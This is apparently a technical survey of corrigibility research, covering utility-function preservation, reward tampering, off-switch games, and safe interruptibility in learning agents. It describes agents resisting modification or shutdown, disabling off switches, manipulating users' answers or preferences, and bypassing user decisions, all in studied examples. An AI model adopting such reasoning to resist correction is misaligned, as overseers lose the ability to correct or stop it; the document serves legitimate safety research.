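The TI-considering agent behaves as an older argument predicts. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007; published in conference proceedings in 2008) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to want to burn them, it would spend its future working against what it now values. The change would be a disaster by the agent's present goal, so the agent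 has a reason to prevent it.

The argument assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goal and that it expects its later actions to serve whatever goal it has by then. The standard agent violates the first assumption because it counts rewards from whichever function is in force when they arrive. The TI-ignoring agent satisfies the first but not the second. It plans as if it would keep protecting books even after someone had given it the goal of burning them, so it sees no harm in the change.

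Omohundro allowed for three exceptions, which correspond to failures of the assumptions above. The first is a utility function that refers to itself, such as one that counts how long the stored utility function has the value zero. An agent satisfies this function best by overwriting it, so it isn't state-based. The second arises when storing the function uses so much memory that the agent does better by deleting parts of it. This violates the privacy assumption, because the stored function affects the world just by taking up space. In the third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent may give itself a desire to retaliate and show this to possible attackers, which makes them less likely to attack. This also violates the privacy assumption.

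Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems about agents that can replace their own utility function at any step. They compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Utility function used to judge the future | Rule assumed for later actions | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | Gives itself an easy goal, then perhaps cares only about survival |
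| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | The current one | The future one | Resists modification |

"Realistic" is the earlier name for TI-considering, and "ignorant" describes the same combination as TI-ignoring.

The theorem about hedonistic agents follows from a limit on total utility. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later steps, so the total can't exceed $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1 reaches this maximum whatever else it does. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it submit a command setting its utility to 1 permanently. After that, it has no reason to play well. A realistic version of the program would leave its utility function alone,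 because it would foresee losing more games if it changed it.

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proved that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt, Filan and colleagues later removed that condition for realistic agents. Even if such an agent breaks ties arbitrarily, any change it makes leaves its later actions optimal by the original utility function. Ignorant agents have no such guarantee, because they value a plan the same whether or not it includes a harmful self-modification.

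Against this argument, Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that an agent doesn't violate instrumental rationality by abandoning a goal, because it then no longer has a goal that it is failing to pursue. In the gridworld, however, the agent chooses its first action while the first reward function is still in force, and its objective includes rewards for later steps, calculated with that function. So when the agent chooses, crossing the user's cell counts as −1 and avoiding the user counts as 1. The objection doesn't affect this calculation, but it casts doubt on the broader claim that having a goal is enough to give an agent an objective of this form.

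### A learning agent that protects its reward model

The theorems describe ideal planners that know how their actions will change them. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method for building similar foresight into ordinary learning algorithms. The agent foresees how it would be changed by what it learns from a new experience.

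The agent keeps a learned model of its rewards and an estimate of the long-run value of each action. When a reward differs enough from the model's prediction, the agent does the following:

1. It trains two temporary copies of itself for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It uses its present reward model and value estimates, held fixed, to score how each copy would behave.
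3. It keeps the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

This combines both of Omohundro's premises: the agent predicts how it would behave after a change and judges that behaviour by its present values.

The researchers tested the method on a variant of rocks and diamonds in which diamonds are worth 1 per step and rocks −1. A switch raises the observed reward for a rock to 10, although the intended task is still to collect diamonds. An ordinary learner exploited the switch. Over ten runs, the new method performed about as well as a learner that received the true rewards, as it did in the six other tasks.

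Looking only one learning step ahead wasn't enough in another gridworld, where comparing the agent before and after that step didn't reliably prevent the unwanted behaviour. The agent changes its behaviour only after its estimates begin to favour the new behaviour, and by then the estimates used for the comparison favour it too.

Freezing the reward model after its initial training and dropping the comparison often worked as well. With this simpler safeguard, the agent still matched the learner with true rewards in five of the seven tasks, but it failed where the frozen model contained errors. Forecasting was also easier in the main tests than it would usually be, because the agent could use the environment's true dynamics to score the two copies.

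The method needs initial experience that doesn't include the exploit, and it made training between 1.8 and 4.2 times slower in the simulated robot tasks. Opryshko and colleagues also warn that an agent with bad initial values may entrench them. The original rocks-and-diamonds puzzle starts with this problem, since an agent that had learned to value rocks would probably reject the experiences that could teach it to collect diamonds.

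Realistic agents in general share this weakness. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that such an agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns more about what people want, it has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove its tendency to explore, if exploring lowers its expected utility.

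### What it costs to ignore the change

A TI-ignoring agent neither resists nor seeks correction. It gathers diamonds in the puzzle because the user stands on its quickest route. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would gather rocks and never visit the user. Designers who rely on this kind of agent need a way to reach it themselves.

The same indifference leaves the reward function open to accidents. Suppose that, after the correction, the quickest route to the diamond crossed the rock tile. The agent would walk over it, leaving both parameters at +1, and would start collecting rocks as well. Hibbard's condition, that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain, would stop it from flipping a parameter for no reason, but not from taking the shorter route, which is itself a gain. A TI-considering agent would go round the tile if it would lose less from the detour than from the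 damage to its reward function. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

A TI-ignoring agent also optimises a hypothetical objective. In the reduced puzzle, it expects a reward of 1 when it crosses the user's cell, but the outcome is worth −1 by the function it planned with. Because it never expects its function to change, it can't prepare for a correction, even a certain one. For example, it may push a rock into a place and soon have to move it out again. An agent that learns its reward function from data the user provides can plan for such updates.

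The hypothetical objective may also restrict how designers can train the agent, because the results the agent actually experiences include the effects of its changed behaviour. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of the learning algorithm SARSA may naturally consider time-inconsistency and that Q-learning may naturally ignore it.

Neither design stops an agent from feeding its reward function false information. In a second version of the puzzle, the reward depends on how many diamonds the agent sees in the goal area, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. The reward function stays the same, but its input no longer matches the grid.

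Hibbard proposed calculating the reward from what the agent believes about the world instead of directly from what it sees. An agent that knows about the pictures wouldn't then be rewarded for them. But the program that forms its beliefs can also change between actions. One version might write "90% sure of state 1, 10% sure of state 2" as (0.9, 0.1), while a later version lists the states in the opposite order and writes (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads these numbers in a fixed order would encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed.

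Another path through a later decision runs from the first action to the next belief-forming program, the next action, the resulting belief and finally the reward. A TI-considering agent may try to keep its old program, even when further training would improve it, unless its reward function changes to match the new one. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to interfere with the training, as long as its reward function stays fixed and the program affects the world only through the agent's actions. An agent can also combine the two approaches, for example by protecting its reward function while remaining indifferent to changes in how it forms beliefs.

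## A robot that learns what its user wants

The agents in the rocks-and-diamonds puzzle pursued the reward function in their program, even when it was wrong. A robot can instead pursue what its user wants and treat whatever the user says or does as evidence of what that is. It can then plan for corrections, because it expects to learn from them.

Such a robot may still have reasons to influence its user. Suppose a kitchen robot doesn't know whether the user wants tea or coffee. It can ask, and then choose a drink:

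$$\text{Question} \to \text{User's answer} \to \text{Robot's choice} \to \text{Reward}.$$

It can also propose tea and give the user a chance to stop it:

$$\text{Proposal} \to \text{User's decision} \to \text{Drink served} \to \text{Reward}.$$

When the robot asks, it still makes the later decision itself and can disregard the answer, but the user makes that decision when the robot waits for permission.

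### Why the robot wants a true answer

If every directed path from a variable to an agent's rewards passes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative about something else. Everitt and colleagues use this general principle in their work on reward tampering.

In the kitchen, suppose tea and coffee are equally likely to be what the user wants. Serving the right drink earns 1 and serving the wrong one earns −1. The user's answer, as the robot hears it, is correct with probability $q$, which is at least one half. A robot that follows the answer expects

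$$q \times 1 + (1-q) \times (-1) = 2q - 1.$$

| What the robot does before choosing | Chance that the answer is correct | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks while the radio is on | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Turns the radio off and asks | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Gets the user to say "tea" whatever they want | 0.5 | 0 |

The robot gains by turning the radio off but loses by forcing the answer, because after making the user say "tea", it knows no more than it did before asking.

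To see why this holds more generally, let $\theta$ be what the user wants, $o$ the answer and $a$ the robot's later action. If the robot uses the answer as well as it can, its expected reward is

$$V = \sum_o \max_a \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta)\,R(\theta, a).$$

The answer enters this formula only through $P(o \mid \theta)$, which describes how answers vary with what the user wants, so no answer has value in itself. Making the answers less reliable, for instance by replacing some of them with coin flips, can't raise the best attainable reward, because the robot could get the same result from the original answers by flipping the coins itself before choosing a drink. Any gain has to come from information that the original answers lacked.

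The argument holds only if the later action serves the same reward as the earlier one. If it might serve a different reward, the robot can have a reason to preserve its reward function, as in the previous section. The robot also has to know how it influenced the answer, since a robot that forgot it had coaxed the user into saying "tea" would take the answer at face value. "More informative" means more useful for the later choice, so a robot might accept worse information about which cup the user likes in return for slightly better information about an allergy.

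In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues had already separated incentives for information from incentives for direct control. Their example is a system that recommends how many calories to eat, based on the step count from a fitness tracker. The system would benefit from better tracker firmware, because a more accurate count leads to better recommendations. It would also benefit if the user exercised more, because exercise improves fitness whatever the system recommends. Their theorem covers only one decision, but the coin-flipping argument extends to a series of later actions if the robot remembers what it has observed and how it influenced those observations.

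### Learning the intended reward function directly

In what Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward function, which it can't observe, and uses data from the user to learn about it. One example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows, and the robot has to infer it from the person's actions.

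Write $\Theta_*$ for the intended reward function and $E_2$ for the data that the user provides at step 2. The robot's first action can affect its reward through the data along the path

$$A_1 \to E_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

The information-only principle applies to this path under three assumptions, which adapt those for changeable reward functions:

- The data don't affect the state of the world directly.
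- The intended reward function doesn't affect how the world changes, so the data carry no information about that.
- The rewards don't depend on the data.

The first and third assumptions ensure that every directed path from the data to a reward passes through one of the robot's later actions. The second ensures that the data provides information only about the intended reward function. So the robot's only reason to influence the data is to learn more about what the user intends. In the rocks-and-diamonds puzzle, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. It learns nothing from a source it knows is unreliable.

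The third assumption is easy to break by accident. Suppose the kitchen robot also earns a bonus of 2 whenever the user says "tea". If it turns the radio off and asks, it expects $0.9 + 1 = 1.9$, because the user says "tea" half the time. Forcing the user to say "tea" earns the bonus every time and nothing on average from the drink, for a total of 2, so the robot now prefers to force the answer.

The diagram also has no arrow into $\Theta_*$, so the robot can't change what the user wants. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that a robot's proposal might change the user's preferences, and that the robot might then have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. A false answer reduces the kitchen robot's reward, but changing what the user wants could increase it. If the robot could persuade everyone to want tea, and its reward depended on their new wishes, it would get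 a reward of 1 every time.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the robot may collect information in ways the user dislikes. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. If ten minutes of questioning raised $q$ from 0.75 to 0.95, the kitchen robot would gain 0.4. It would refrain only if it believed the harm to the user from the questioning itself outweighed that gain.

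A wrong model of the user causes a different problem. The robot never observes the intended reward function or the rewards it produces, so it can't check from experience how the user's answers relate to them, and its designers have to specify that relation. They might assume that the user acts approximately rationally, but this may not hold for answers the robot has tampered with. Suppose the robot's model treats an answer given under pressure as 95% reliable, but a user under pressure always says "tea". The robot expects to earn 0.9 by applying pressure but earns 0.

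### Using the answer the user would have given

Everitt and colleagues describe a second design that avoids this problem. The designers choose a fixed policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, that should influence the user's feedback as little as possible. The agent then maximises the reward function that the user *would* have given it if it had followed that policy. In the kitchen, the safe policy might be to ask once and wait quietly. The robot would try to serve whatever drink the user would have named if it had done so.

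Coaxing the user into saying "tea" can't change what they would have said without coaxing, and only makes their actual answer a worse guide to that hypothetical answer. If reward functions are private, uninformative and state-based, as in the previous section, the agent's only reason to influence its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the hypothetical one.

Suppose the safe policy in the rocks and diamonds example is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to a reward function that rewards diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Its designers don't need to specify how feedback relates to the user's true wishes. The agent can learn how feedback is produced, as long as the process is the same in the actual and hypothetical cases.

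But the robot can do no better than the hypothetical feedback allows. If users misspeak 10% of the time even when nobody disturbs them, a robot that predicts their answers perfectly earns a reward of 1 by its own objective but only 0.8 by their true wishes. The robot may also ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. For example, if it breaks the kettle and the user asks for juice instead, the robot may keep trying to make tea.

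Everitt and colleagues suggest combining either design with the TI-ignoring approach, so that the agent plans as if nobody will change its learning process. The agent then has no reason to resist if the user replaces that process with one that keeps the current reward function fixed. The user can therefore intervene if the learning goes wrong.

### Orders as evidence

A robot can also learn what a person wants from the person's orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) introduced a model in which a person gives a robot an order at each step and the robot decides whether to follow it. They called this model a supervision POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). The person's preferences, which the robot doesn't know, determine the rewards.

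van Merwijk and colleagues used this model to illustrate their theorem on the value of information. They treated the person as part of the environment, with a fixed rule for giving orders. The path

$$\text{Order} \leftarrow \text{Person's preferences} \to \text{Reward}$$

is open when the robot chooses its action, so their procedure removes none of the links from orders to actions. For some probabilities and rewards, then, observing an order has positive value. The result is the same for CIRL, which has an extra arrow from each of the person's actions to the next state of the world. But that arrow breaks the first assumption of direct learning. A CIRL robot might ask the user to fetch the milk because it wants to see whether they take milk, or just because it wants the milk.

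Treating orders as evidence doesn't always lead to obedience. Suppose the user wants the same drink every day and names the wrong one a quarter of the time. They order tea on Monday, tea on Tuesday and coffee on Wednesday. Given all three orders, the chance that they want tea is

$$\frac{0.75^2 \times 0.25}{0.75^2 \times 0.25 + 0.25^2 \times 0.75} = 0.75,$$

so the robot should serve tea on Wednesday. Milli and colleagues proved that the best robot follows every order if and only if the person always gives the best order. In their simulations with imperfect people, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only orders that were in fact best.

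### When deferring beats acting

In the supervision model, the robot always makes the final decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied when a robot would rather leave that decision to a person. The robot is considering an action whose value to the user is $U$. The user knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the user to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's reward is the same as the user's, so the two never disagree about what would be a good outcome.

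Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −8, with equal probability:

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect user | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Defer to a user who errs with probability $p$ | $10(1-p)$ | $-8p$ | $5 - 9p$ |

Deferring to a perfect user is worth 4 more than acting. Deferring to an imperfect user is worth less than acting when $5 - 9p < 1$, that is, when $p > 4/9$.

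The general condition takes only a line to derive. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the user allows an action of value $U$. Then

$$\text{defer} - \text{act} = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \mathbb{E}[U] = -P(\text{stop})\;\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{stop}].$$

Deferring beats acting exactly when the actions the user stops would be harmful on average. In the example, an action the user has stopped is good with probability $p$, so its average value is $10p - 8(1-p) = 18p - 8$, which is negative only if $p$ is below 4/9. Similarly, deferring beats switching off when the actions the user allows are beneficial on average.

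A rational user stops only harmful actions, so the robot never loses by deferring to such a user. It strictly gains if it thinks its action could be good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the result that free information can't harm a single decision-maker.

The robot's incentive therefore depends on the link between the action's value and the user's decision. If the user pressed the switch at random, the press would carry no information about the action's value. The average value of a stopped action would still be 1, and the robot would do better to act. The user can follow a fixed rule, however, as long as it responds to $U$. In the example above, the user's error rate never changes, and the robot still gains by deferring whenever $p$ is below 4/9.

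The more confident the robot is, the fewer errors it can tolerate:

| Chance that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect user | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8.2% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that deferring beats the better of the other two options by

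$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction}),$$

where $\pi'$ is the rate at which the user becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and a correction means that the user overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the user's sensitivity to $U$. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections had nothing to do with $U$.

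Designers could try to make the robot defer more by making it less confident than the evidence warrants, but this can lower the average reward. Suppose an action is good with probability 0.99, the robot believes the probability is 0.5, and the user errs 5% of the time. The robot defers and earns about 9.40 on average, whereas acting would have earned 9.82. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the average reward was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra deference reduced the reward more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

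### Mistaken users and mistaken robots

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes refuse to defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child can't judge how well it is driving. This is reasonable if the car is right about the task and about its passenger.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examined robots that are wrong about what people value. In one game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus in the robot's version of this formula. The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders. In 5% of all cases, the robot is faulty and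 $\theta$ is 1, so the result is −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can't make up this loss because they are worth at most 2 each.

Letting the human order a shutdown after the risky action has begun doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey, because its faulty reward function makes shutting down worth less than continuing. If programmers hard-code obedience to shutdown orders instead, the human can order the safe action first and then a shutdown. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot can foresee its hard-coded response, so it will avoid the state where the shutdown order works if it can reach its goal another way.

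This doesn't contradict the theorem about rational users, which assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey replies that people need a shutdown button most when their other safeguards have failed, and the designers' model of human values is one of those safeguards. The reply seems right to the extent that the button is a last resort, because a robot that defers on the basis of its model may not defer when the model is wrong.

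Milli and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They found that a robot is less obedient than it should be if its model leaves out something people care about, and more obedient if its model includes irrelevant features. Designers who are unsure should therefore include too many features rather than too few. A robot that estimates preferences by maximum likelihood (choosing those that make the orders most probable) should nearly always follow the first order it gets. If it wouldn't, it can infer that its model is missing something and start to defer.

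Neth's objections apply even to a robot with a good model. I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information can't hurt assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse information because it could be misleading. And exact updating is computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should allow for some chance of getting it wrong. Neth shows that any such chance makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation. These arguments remove the guarantee, but they don't show that refusals would be common. In the example with a perfect user, the robot gains 4 by deferring, and a small risk of an updating error wouldn't outweigh that.

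The guarantee is more fragile when the robot is already confident. Neth adapts an example by Stuart Russell in which a robot assistant may book an expensive hotel. The robot believes that the booking's value to its user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a rational user first is worth 40.5. Neth then supposes that the robot sometimes mishears "yes" as "no" and the reverse. If this happens with probability $\varepsilon$, asking and doing as it hears is worth

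$$40.5(1 - \varepsilon) - 0.5\varepsilon = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon,$$

which is less than 40 once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%. Hearing the answer still can't hurt a robot that remains free to ignore it. The loss comes from being bound by the answer, so a robot can value learning without valuing deference.

### Other sources of information

An important limit of the model, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, is that the user's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Suppose the user in the example errs 20% of the time, so that deferring has an expected value of 3.2. If the robot can instead disable the switch and read the user's diary, which is wrong only 10% of the time, the expected value is 4.1.

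The robot could also read the diary and leave the switch alone. But after a favourable entry it is 90% sure that the action is good, and by the table above it would defer only to a user who errs less than 8.2% of the time. With better information, the robot expects to be more useful but is less willing to defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also concludes that deference depends on where the robot can get information as well as on how well calibrated its beliefs are.

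The robot may also know things that the user doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

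| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always defers, its waiting gives the user no information about the code. The user's best rule is then to allow the code only on version 2.0, which earns $(-1 + 5)/4 = 1$ on average. The average rises to $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75$ if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and defers only when the code is for version 2.0. The user can then infer from the assistant's waiting that the code is for version 2.0. So in the best joint plan, the assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user whose interests it shares.

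If the user knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, the assistant always defers in some optimal plan. The assistant never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the user knows. Garber and colleagues found cases where a better-informed user, or a less informed assistant, leads to less deference. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can also reduce deference, although it never lowers their best joint reward.

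### Later versions of the game

So far, the robot has faced no penalty for asking the user. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results depend on this assumption. In the table of confidence levels, a robot that is 99% sure gains only 0.08 by deferring to a perfect user, so any penalty above 0.08 for taking the user's time would make it act without asking.

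Other extensions changed what the robot believes about the user. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reformulated the problem so that it can cover kinds of human error other than the original's random noise. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates preferences, and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate $U$ from them. The robot never disables its switch when the human is fully rational, but when the human is imperfect, it can leave the switch enabled only if its model leaves some uncertainty about $U$. This agrees with the original result for a robot that is certain of $U$.

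*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL agent shuts down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to. The agent must be able to carry out the shutdown and must know whatever the human has observed. The human must also never request a shutdown when continuing would be better. The last condition excludes mistaken requests like the toddler's, so the result doesn't help answer the harder question of which mistaken requests a robot should obey.

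Researchers also disagree about how much obedience to require. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) compares a broad definition by Soares and colleagues, which also forbids manipulating the programmers, with a narrower one by Thornley. Thornley's agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to cause or prevent the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. The 2026 paper requires obedience only in specified circumstances, and lets an agent encourage its own shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe. A car that ignores a toddler pressing its shutdown button could meet the paper's standard but not Thornley's. Thornley has also proposed agents with no preference between shorter and longer courses of events. *The Veto Variable* notes that such an agent could accept being switched off without being uncertain about its goal.

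## Learning algorithms when a later action may be overridden

The robot in the off-switch game leaves its switch alone because it expects to gain from the user's judgement. A learning program may also leave its switch alone simply because its estimates of future reward exclude the times when someone stops it. Whether the estimates exclude those times depends mainly on the learning rule's term for the value of the next step.

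### Two ways to value the next step

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route or a detour. The short route leads into a corridor, where going on earns a reward of 1 and stopping earns 0. Half the time, a supervisor replaces the robot's action in the corridor with a stop. The detour avoids the corridor and pays 0.8. The robot's choice of route can affect its reward along the path

$$\text{Route} \to \text{Corridor} \to \text{Action executed there} \to \text{Reward}.$$

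The robot learns by trial and error. It keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, and usually takes the action with the highest entry. After each step, it moves one entry part of the way towards a target. The Q-learning update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The target assumes that the best next action will follow. SARSA, another standard algorithm, uses the next action that actually occurs:

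$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\right].$$

This example uses $\gamma = 1$ and ignores the robot's occasional random exploratory actions. If the robot records the actions it executes, both algorithms learn that continuing in the corridor is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. For the short route, the Q-learning target is always 1, even on trips when the supervisor steps in. The SARSA target is 1 on half the trips and 0 on the others, so its entry for that route settles around 0.5.

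| Algorithm | Action recorded | Value of going on in the corridor | Value of the short route | Route taken | Average reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Executed | 1 | 1 | Short | 0.5 |
| SARSA | Executed | 1 | 0.5 | Detour | 0.8 |
| Q-learning | Chosen | 0.5 | 0.5 | Detour | 0.8 |

In the first row, the robot expects 1 and earns 0.5, and more training doesn't correct the error. The 1 is what the short route would be worth if nobody intervened. The robot resembles the agents that ignore time-inconsistency, which plan as if their later actions would follow their present reward function. SARSA's choice, by contrast, depends on how often the supervisor intervenes. If the probability of intervention is $p$, the short route is worth $1-p$, and the robot takes the detour when $p$ is above 0.2.

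The third row shows that Q-learning alone doesn't make the robot ignore the supervisor. If the robot records the action it chose, "go on" earns 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so its entry falls to 0.5, as it would if a slippery floor made the action fail half the time.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers an operator who has to stop a robot repeatedly while it is still learning. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person has to shut it down and bring it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its operators still want the boxes from outside.

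Their proposal was to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour and not as an event in its environment. An interruption scheme has three parts: a function $I(s)$ for how likely state $s$ is to call for an interruption, a policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ that the agent follows when interrupted, and a cap $\theta_t$ on the probability of interruption at time $t$. An agent with policy $\pi$ then executes action $a$ with probability

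$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - \theta_t I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

The policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for every $I$ and every $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is some sequence of caps rising to 1 for which

$$V^{*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \to 0.$$

Here $h_t$ is the history that the agent produces while people are interrupting it. $V^{\pi}$ is the value of following $\pi$ from then on without further interruptions, and $V^{*}$ is the best value attainable on the same assumption. So the agent has to learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. (A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time goes to 0.)

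An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives can fail this test. Orseau and Armstrong give an example with two states and $\gamma = 0.5$. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second state, where it earns 1 again unless an interruption reduces that to 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth $1/(1-0.5) = 2$ and staying is worth $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$. If interruptions happen at least half the time in the second state, moving is worth at most 1.75, so the agent stays. It is never interrupted again, but its value stays 0.2 below the optimum without interruptions.

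SARSA learns the values of the interrupted policy, so it makes this choice and fails even the weaker version. Q-learning satisfies the stronger version. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa repairs SARSA with a small change. It draws the next action in the target from the agent's own policy, whether or not the agent executes that action. In the corridor, the target for the short route would then be 1, as in Q-learning.

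### Why the interruptions must sometimes fail

If the supervisor stopped the delivery robot every time it entered the corridor, the robot would never learn what reward it would get for continuing. The Q-learning guarantee therefore requires the interrupted agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. It also requires the agent's own policy to become greedy in the limit, meaning that it eventually always picks the action with the highest Q-value.

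These conditions are compatible if exploration and the exceptions to interruption both become rare slowly enough. On the $n$th visit to a state, let the agent explore with probability $c/\sqrt{n}$ and let the cap be $1 - c'/\sqrt{n}$, with both constants above 0 and at most 1. If $m$ actions are available, the agent tries any particular one on that visit with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{m} \times \frac{c}{\sqrt n} \times \frac{c'}{\sqrt n} = \frac{cc'}{mn}.$$

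The sum of $1/n$ over all visits is infinite, so the agent keeps trying every action. With $c = c' = 1$, an agent on its 10,000th visit explores 1% of the time, and an interruption takes effect 99% of the time. If the exploration rate and the chance that an interruption does not take effect both shrank as $1/n$ instead, the sum would be finite and the argument would fail.

The cap limits the probability that the button works when someone presses it. The guarantee therefore requires the button to fail sometimes during learning, which is a drawback for an emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the cap could rise faster. Their proof also assumes a finite set of states, each reachable from every other, so it doesn't cover a robot that can damage itself beyond repair. For more general environments, they proved the weaker version of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that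 no computer could run.

Scheduled interruptions raise a different problem, because an agent that knows it will be stopped at 2 a.m. should plan its work around the stop. Orseau and Armstrong thought this might need a completely different solution. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the framework to several agents, each of which people can interrupt independently.

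### An off switch and a flask of whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tested the prediction on agents that use neural networks instead of tables. In one grid, the shorter route to the goal crosses a cell where the agent has a 50% chance of being held until the episode ends. A longer route passes a button that disables this interruption. A2C, an actor-critic method, learned to use the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions only after the researchers changed it to learn from the action executed instead of the action it had proposed.

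In a second grid, ignoring the change to the agent's later actions is a mistake. The agent earns 50 for reaching some gold and can earn 5 on the way by drinking whisky, after which 90% of its actions are random. Rainbow drank the whisky because its target was calculated as if the agent would walk straight to the gold afterwards. With a SARSA update, Rainbow learned to avoid the whisky.

The original Rainbow also uses multi-step targets, which add up the rewards from several actual steps and then add the estimated value of what follows. Leike and colleagues switched this feature off because, with three steps, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Multi-step targets include the consequences of actions the agent didn't choose, so an agent based on Q-learning can still take overrides into account.

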